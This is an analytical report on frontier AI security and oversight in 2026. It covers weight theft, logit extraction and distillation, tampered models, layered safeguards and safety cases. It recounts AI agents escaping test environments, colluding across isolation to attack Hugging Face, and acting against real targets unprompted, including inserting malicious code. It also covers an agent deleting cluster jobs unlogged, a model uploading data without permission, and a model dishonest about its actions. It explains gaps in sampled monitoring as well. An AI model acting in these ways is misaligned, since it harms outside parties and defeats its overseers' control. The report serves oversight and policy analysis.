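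There is little public sign that independent experts have verified any of this. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, had to estimate companies' levels because the companies don't publish them. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best third-party assessments of AI companies lack features normal in older industries, such as independent auditors with extensive access to non-public information. It recommends auditing the whole organisation instead of one system at a time.

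Two lapses at Anthropic support that recommendation. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several models. They had access to Mythos Preview, then the most restricted of these models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and the contractors took no weights.

The other lapse lasted much longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological classifiers did not run on the contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. ai.rud.is explains that the setting that turned them off also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse. An auditor who inspected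 only how the weights were stored would have missed both lapses.

### What the scores reveal

A customer who never touches the weights can still learn something about them. A language model's last layer turns a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, into one score, or logit, for each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z=Wh,\qquad W\in\mathbb{R}^{V\times d},\qquad d\ll V$$

If a model had three tokens and a hidden layer of two numbers, every list of scores it could produce would lie on one flat plane in three-dimensional space. Somebody who collected a few lists could find the plane. A real model might have 100,000 tokens and *d* = 4,000, but the same reasoning applies. Placing *n* lists of scores side by side gives a matrix

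$$Z=WH,\qquad \operatorname{rank}(Z)\le d,$$

where the rank is the number of columns that are not combinations of others. As *n* grows, the rank stops rising at *d*, which reveals the width of the hidden layer. The lists also determine *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates *A*, because $WH=(WA)(A^{-1}H)$ for any invertible *A*.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that this worked on commercial services. For under $20, they recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, now obsolete, and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google responded by restricting how customers could combine the features that exposed the scores. A provider can also add noise to the scores or report fewer of them, but this leaves less information for researchers who use the scores to measure a model's confidence.

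The theft did expose part of the model, but only a small part. In the example above, *W* has 400 million parameters, or 0.2% of a model with 200 billion, and nobody can run the model with only those. The result is still a useful warning, because the companies had presumably regarded the scores as harmless.

A model's answers can also contain passages from its training data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that models are most likely to reproduce text that was rare or that appeared many times in training. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, including some people's contact details. Developers can remove duplicates before training, or plant harmless unique strings and test whether the finished model reproduces them. Neither measure protects a customer's letter stored in a log or in a database that the insurer's agent can search, so the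 insurer also has to control who can read the logs and the database.

### Copying behaviour through queries

A competitor who wants a model's abilities can skip the weights altogether and use distillation, training his own model on the answers to his requests:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q,\;y\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here π_T is the copied model, or teacher, π_φ is the student, and *Q* is the set of requests the copier chose to send. Training makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answers to requests in *Q*, but does not directly constrain its answers to other requests.

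Anthropic has reported about 16 million exchanges of this kind from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 per account, fewer than many legitimate business customers send, so per-account limits would hardly have helped. Anthropic has to detect when thousands of accounts are working together. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts copying as successful if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the copier's model at coding, hacking or biology. A hundred accounts could collect 10,000 transcripts by sending a hundred requests each.

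These figures come from Anthropic's own logs, and outsiders have no good way to check them. A developer also has commercial reasons to describe a competitor's heavy use as theft. Large-scale copying is plausible because distillation is cheap and works well, but nobody has independently established how much of any rival model's ability came from copying.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* claims that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is certainly true of classifiers and monitors, which the copier never receives. Whether the student learns to refuse depends on *Q*. A copier who asks only for working code collects few refusals, so the student learns few. There is some independent evidence that a student can even lose refusals it already had. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning Llama-2 on the Alpaca dataset, which consists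 of answers from an OpenAI model, weakened its refusals. But a copier who wanted a safe model could include refusals on purpose, and experiments with subliminal learning suggest that other traits may pass on without anyone intending it.

Anthropic's main defences limit what other models can learn from its models' answers. Users see a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. A small model also replaces any passage of 50 to 500 tokens written between two tool calls with a shorter paraphrase. Anthropic tested these defences by training base models on real transcripts with and without them. The defences clearly reduced how much the trained models improved at coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. As of July 2026, they applied only to Fable 5, and the company described them as "not yet highly robust". They also leave honest customers with less information about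 how the model reached its answer.

Anthropic also plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a campaign may be visible only across many requests. Customers who had opted out of data storage would lose some privacy, and Anthropic would have another store of sensitive text to protect. Anthropic acknowledges that as copying a model through the service becomes harder, stealing its weights becomes more attractive.

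### Tampered models and software

An attacker may prefer to change a model rather than copy it. Training depends on much software from other organisations, and companies that start from a public model usually download it from a hub such as Hugging Face. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list possible problems with such a download, including altered weights, a malicious adapter (a small file that modifies a model), a manipulated tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and loading code that runs an attacker's program.

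The insurer can reduce the last risk by opening downloaded models in an isolated environment, with a loader that reads only numbers and does not run code. It can also check a file's digital signature to confirm who published the file and that nobody has altered it since. Neither measure detects a backdoor that the publisher trained into the model before signing it, so the insurer still needs the tests for hidden behaviour described earlier.

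A developer also wants to know that its service is running the model it approved. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks live traffic to verify whether answers came from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, the company began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, and the signatures have exposed one rare, harmless fault.

### Tests that reached real systems

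To find out how dangerous a model is, testers often run it without its usual safeguards. The test environment may then be the only barrier between the model and outside computers. In 2026, AI agents from four leading developers got outside their test environments.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

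On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to a configuration error that left the models connected to the internet in an environment run by another company.

Agents from Meta and Google also reached outside systems during tests, and both cases involved the same contractor, Irregular. The company had expertise in security, since its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report on weight security, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The connection doesn't prove that Irregular caused both incidents, but it shows that safety testing can have a shared weak point. Few companies have the skill to run such tests, and if several developers hire the same one, a single mistake in its standard set-up can affect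 them all.

A configuration error explains how a model reached the internet, but not why it attacked anyone there. The UK AI Security Institute's test in late July is more informative about the reason, because the testers deliberately gave the models internet access. They ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs (about 8%), a model acted against real targets without being told to. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into someone else's open-source project. Better isolation would have prevented the harm without changing what the models were inclined to do.

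Monitoring did little to help. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic where its monitor checked only 0.2% of requests. If the monitor picks requests independently, it has an 18% chance of checking at least one request from an incident that lasts 100 requests, and an 86% chance for one that lasts 1,000. In another case, an agent on one of Anthropic's computing clusters deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because nothing had recorded what the agent did. The company discovered the problem when it noticed the missing jobs.

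### Pauses and new precautions

Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and planned an independent review with METR. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused other work in which its most capable models use tools.

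These pauses were costly, which is some evidence that the companies took the incidents seriously. But outsiders can't tell from the pauses whether the new precautions work. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to OpenAI unless it publishes something like a safety case for training.

In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. On 19 October it reported that it had built prototypes of isolated environments and done real work in them to see how much they reduced productivity. It planned to move some systems that run models into such environments soon, but had put much less effort into their physical security. It also aims to have a central record of all its critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching that record for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Most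 of the security improvements on its wider list are due by July 2027.

Anthropic is also doing more of its own testing. It compared an automated attacker with the people who had entered its bounty programme for biological classifiers. The automated attacker matched or beat the best person in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days to do work that had taken people weeks or months. Testing in-house reduces the number of contractors whose mistakes can cause an incident, but it also removes an outside check. Anthropic has promised to give independent evaluators a place inside the company, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access and protect the evaluators' independence.

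RAND's SL4 requires both staff and automated programs to keep trying to take the weights out. Testers could apply the same inexpensive precaution to a test environment. Before each run, an ordinary program would try to connect to the outside world, and the test would not start if the program succeeded. This would probably have caught the open connection that Anthropic described, but it would not catch an agent that finds a route nobody thought to check.

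## How separate safeguards combine

A developer might check a test environment's connections, monitor the agent inside it and isolate the network around it. The developer expects each safeguard to fail sometimes and relies on the others to catch what it misses. This works less well when the safeguards miss the same things.

### The arithmetic of common causes

Suppose a harmful request has to get past three safeguards, each of which misses 5% of such requests. If the misses are independent, the probability that all three miss is

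$$p_1\,p_2\,p_3=0.05^3=0.000125,$$

which is 0.0125%, or one request in 8,000. Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's misses have one shared cause, such as a language that was rare in the training data behind all three. For *n* safeguards with the same miss rate *p* and a shared fraction β, the probability is roughly

$$P\approx\beta p+\big[(1-\beta)p\big]^n .$$

The first term is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. The second, for misses that coincide by chance, is 0.0064%. The total is about 1%, or 80 times the figure for independent safeguards.

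| Safeguards | Requests that pass all of them, if misses are independent | The same, if a fifth of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.006% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.0003% |

When safeguards share a cause of failure, the second safeguard still helps a great deal, but the third and fourth add almost nothing. Halving β, the fraction of each safeguard's failures that come from the shared cause, would roughly halve the probability that all the safeguards fail together.

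The formula assumes that the shared cause defeats every safeguard and that all other misses are independent. It also assumes that any safeguard can stop a request by itself. That isn't true of classifiers that run in stages, where a request gets through if either stage misses it. Two stages that each miss 5% therefore let through almost 10%.

These rates don't hold against an attacker who discovers the shared cause. Even an attacker who hasn't discovered it, but sends 100 different harmful requests, has about a 64% chance of getting at least one past the three safeguards with a shared cause, compared with about 1% if the safeguards are independent.

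A developer can't find β by testing each safeguard separately and multiplying the results. Testing them together can reveal shared failures with only a few hundred requests. If 1% of harmful requests get past all three safeguards, a representative sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If the safeguards fail independently, that chance is only about 4%, so even one such request is strong evidence that their failures are linked.

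### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models agreed on 42% of these questions on average, against 13% by chance. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed on 60%, against 33% by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, though neither company had announced any connection.

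Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. On the Stanford data, accuracy mattered more than sharing a company, which raised agreement by only about two percentage points.

Their hiring experiment is closer to a set of safeguards because it measures how often many screeners reject the same person. Each simulated firm ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen at random. Some of this agreement is reasonable, since some applicants are a poor fit, but the 20 rankings were clearly not independent.

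For safeguards, what matters is how often both miss a request, since two filters that only answer "allow" or "block" can't make different kinds of miss. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that can be applied to this question:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*₍obs₎ is how often two models agree, taking account of the probability each gives to every answer, and *c*₍exp₎ is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. When κ is 0, the models agree no more than independent models would, and the maximum is 1. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests, κ = 0.2 means that both miss about 1.2% of requests, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. The earlier formula gives a similar result with a shared fifth.

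Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a second experiment, nine models judged other models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves (average correlation 0.84). After controlling for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a more capable Llama model 67% correct.

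Both studies can overcount shared mistakes. If the answer key to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked as making the same mistake. This would happen more often with better models, so it could explain part of the trend with accuracy. The models are also old by now, and neither study tested filters on harmful requests. Anthropic's 2026 work on classifiers provides more direct evidence that the type of safeguard matters, because a probe on the main model's activations and a separate classifier disagreed more than two separate classifiers did.

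### What diversity costs

Buying the second model from another company only modestly reduces the errors the two models share. Kim and colleagues' analysis of the Hugging Face data implies that when two models of average accuracy are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 54% of the time if they have the same company and architecture, and about 40% of the time if they share neither. Chance would give 13%, so changing both removes only about a third of the agreement above chance. Safeguards that work in different ways should share fewer errors.

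| Additional safeguard | Why its misses may differ | What it costs | What could still defeat it along with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model from another developer | Different training choices | Computing time, and another company may see the data | Similar web text, or an attack that works on many models |
| A fixed rule in ordinary software | Clever wording cannot change it | Somebody has to define the forbidden action, and some legitimate work will break the rule | An action the rule's author did not foresee |
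| A person | Can use knowledge that the model lacks | Time and wages, and attention fades | A misleading summary written by the model being checked |
| A physical or network limit | Works whatever the model intends | Slower work and equipment | A forgotten connection, or harm through a permitted one |

Developers rarely publish what resources their safeguards require. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Stronger isolation required substantial engineering work and delayed research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company considered it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access. That decision makes sense because removing the connection blocks even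 attacks that a monitor would fail to recognise.

Adding a different kind of safeguard can also make a system worse if the new one is poor. Suppose a second filter misses 60% of harmful requests. Even if its misses are independent of the first filter's, it still lets through about 60% of the harmful requests that the first one missed, and it adds its own false alarms. A developer with a limited budget should compare the system's misses and false refusals with and without the new safeguard.

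### Finding and repairing failures

A log of each safeguard's decisions can reveal a shared cause of misses before it does serious harm. In the example with three safeguards, if the misses are independent, requests that get past exactly two should outnumber those that get past all three by 57 to 1. If a fifth of the misses have a shared cause, requests that get past all three are about twice as common as those that get past exactly two. To see this pattern, the developer has to run all three safeguards on a sample of harmful test requests, even after one has blocked them.

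Logs are useful for investigating an agent only if the agent can't alter them. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends storing records of agents' work in accounts where data can be written once and never changed. This protects against deliberate tampering and careless editing, but it doesn't help if the system never recorded an action.

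Developers need to respond quickly because an attacker can reuse a successful attack until the safeguard is repaired. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. Help Net Security reports that staff should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after detection. That is a long time for a program, but much shorter than the days OpenAI took to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

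Repairing a faulty model may require withdrawing it or returning to an earlier version. If it has already written training data for other models or graded their answers, repair can require more. OpenAI recommends that developers be able to trace all such uses and undo their effects, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that this is necessary, since harmless-looking data can carry one model's traits to another.

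Other companies can fix a weakness they share only if they hear about it. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for reporting unauthorised behaviour, and six cases. The framework covers incidents that caused no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one case, a model uploaded research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file.

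OpenAI still decides what to publish. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that OpenAI officials knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said it had not considered this a security incident. The company acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. It described the six cases as an initial selection that could not show how common such behaviour was.

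In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation explains that international aviation rules direct accident investigators to prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame. OpenAI, by contrast, proposes holding senior managers accountable for incidents through their performance reviews. This would give managers a reason to prevent incidents, but also to classify them as minor. Rewarding prompt reporting, including of failed attempts, would reduce that conflict.

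### What goes into a safety case

A safety case has to connect these pieces and explain why the evidence supports the developer's claim. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). Anthropic thinks a full case for an AI system could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

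OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and offers initial guidelines in three parts.

The first part is technical, and starts with evidence that the model is unlikely to misbehave. Developers should review training tasks for loopholes, penalise cheating, and hide the model's reasoning from automated graders. They should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which the run cannot continue. They should then show that the model could not escape if it tried, partly by letting saved versions of frontier models attack the test environment. Finally, live monitoring should catch misbehaviour and automatically pause the run if nobody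 responds to a serious alert in time.

The second part covers decisions. Several senior people, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each review the case and be able to veto the run. The documents should record dissent and remaining risks. In the third part, investigators look for the cause of each incident, ask why existing checks did or didn't detect it, and publish what they find.

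The evidence for all three technical safeguards may be wrong for the same reason. If a model recognised tests and deliberately held back, its alignment tests would look good. It might also make only a weak attempt to escape, so the environment would look secure. If it left its plans out of its written reasoning, the monitor could miss them too. A developer can make this shared failure less likely by having people, ordinary software and models from other companies attack the same environment.

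There is some reason to take seriously the possibility that a model would hold back in containment tests. thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was not always honest with users about what it had done. This shows that a model's own account can be a poor basis for a safety case, though it is not evidence that Astra held back in containment tests.

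### Can a safety case give false assurance?

The company that writes a safety case wants the training run to go ahead, yet it selects the tests and its managers decide whether the evidence is enough. A long document can make their judgement look more rigorous than it is. thezvi thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company followed them fully, but still not an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Among other things, he worries that they rely on listing the remaining risks, since a list leaves out whatever nobody has thought of.

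Suppose 100 planned runs are dangerous and reviewers approve half of them. The review process then prevents 50 dangerous runs, which is well worth doing. But if approval makes the company so confident that it relaxes other precautions, and each of the 50 approved dangerous runs does more than twice as much harm as a result, the company would have done better without the process.

A written safety case at least lets critics find weaknesses, such as three safeguards that all depend on honest reasoning, which would be hard to discover from a general promise to be careful. Internal review can also stop a product, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The danger of false assurance is therefore mainly a reason to publish the case, or show it to an outsider who can reject it, and to state in advance which findings would stop the run. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe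 the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as still nascent, so nobody should treat the current guidelines as a tested method.

OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee these decisions. This makes the final judgement somewhat independent of the training team, but the committee still belongs to the same organisation.

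### What developers must do and what they have promised

As of December 2026, outside checks on these safeguards are a mixture of law, voluntary standards and company promises.

| Measure | Weaknesses it covers | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning | Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and misuse | Nobody, since it is advice and a shared vocabulary | Current edition published in 2025 |
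| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, security commitments | Theft of weights, unauthorised access and insiders, for the most capable models | The European Commission's AI Office enforces the underlying law, but signing the code is voluntary | Legal duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Whether a large developer complies with its safety duties | An independent auditor that the developer hires, every year | Law in effect from January 2027, audit duty from January 2028 |
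| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Misaligned behaviour, its detection, and the quality of tests | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Agreements signed on 16 November 2026 |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Training, deployment and safety practices | Accenture first, with non-profit pilots under discussion | Announced by October 2026 |

The European rules are legally binding, but they may miss some of the activities that caused trouble in 2026, such as the internal test in which agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian rules, applies to models it has released. The framework covers internal use only where a model might get around oversight.

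Illinois has the first American law that requires outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement covers frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The duties to publish a safety framework and submit to audits begin a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A compliance audit can show that a company follows its framework even if the framework overlooks common-cause failure.

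The embedded evaluators can look more closely because they work inside the company. Anthropic has promised them access comparable to an employee's. But Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and the two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

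OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's first assessment covers one large training run. None of the four evaluators checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's pledge.

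Apollo secured some useful protections. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove material merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the removals affect its conclusions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed in September.

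More access would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether test results apply outside the settings tested. Several evaluators can also miss the same failure if they all depend on the developer to choose which records and employees they see. Hiring another evaluator on the same terms would help little. Letting each evaluator choose some records at random would help more, as would protecting employees who report problems directly, a protection Illinois will require from January 2027.
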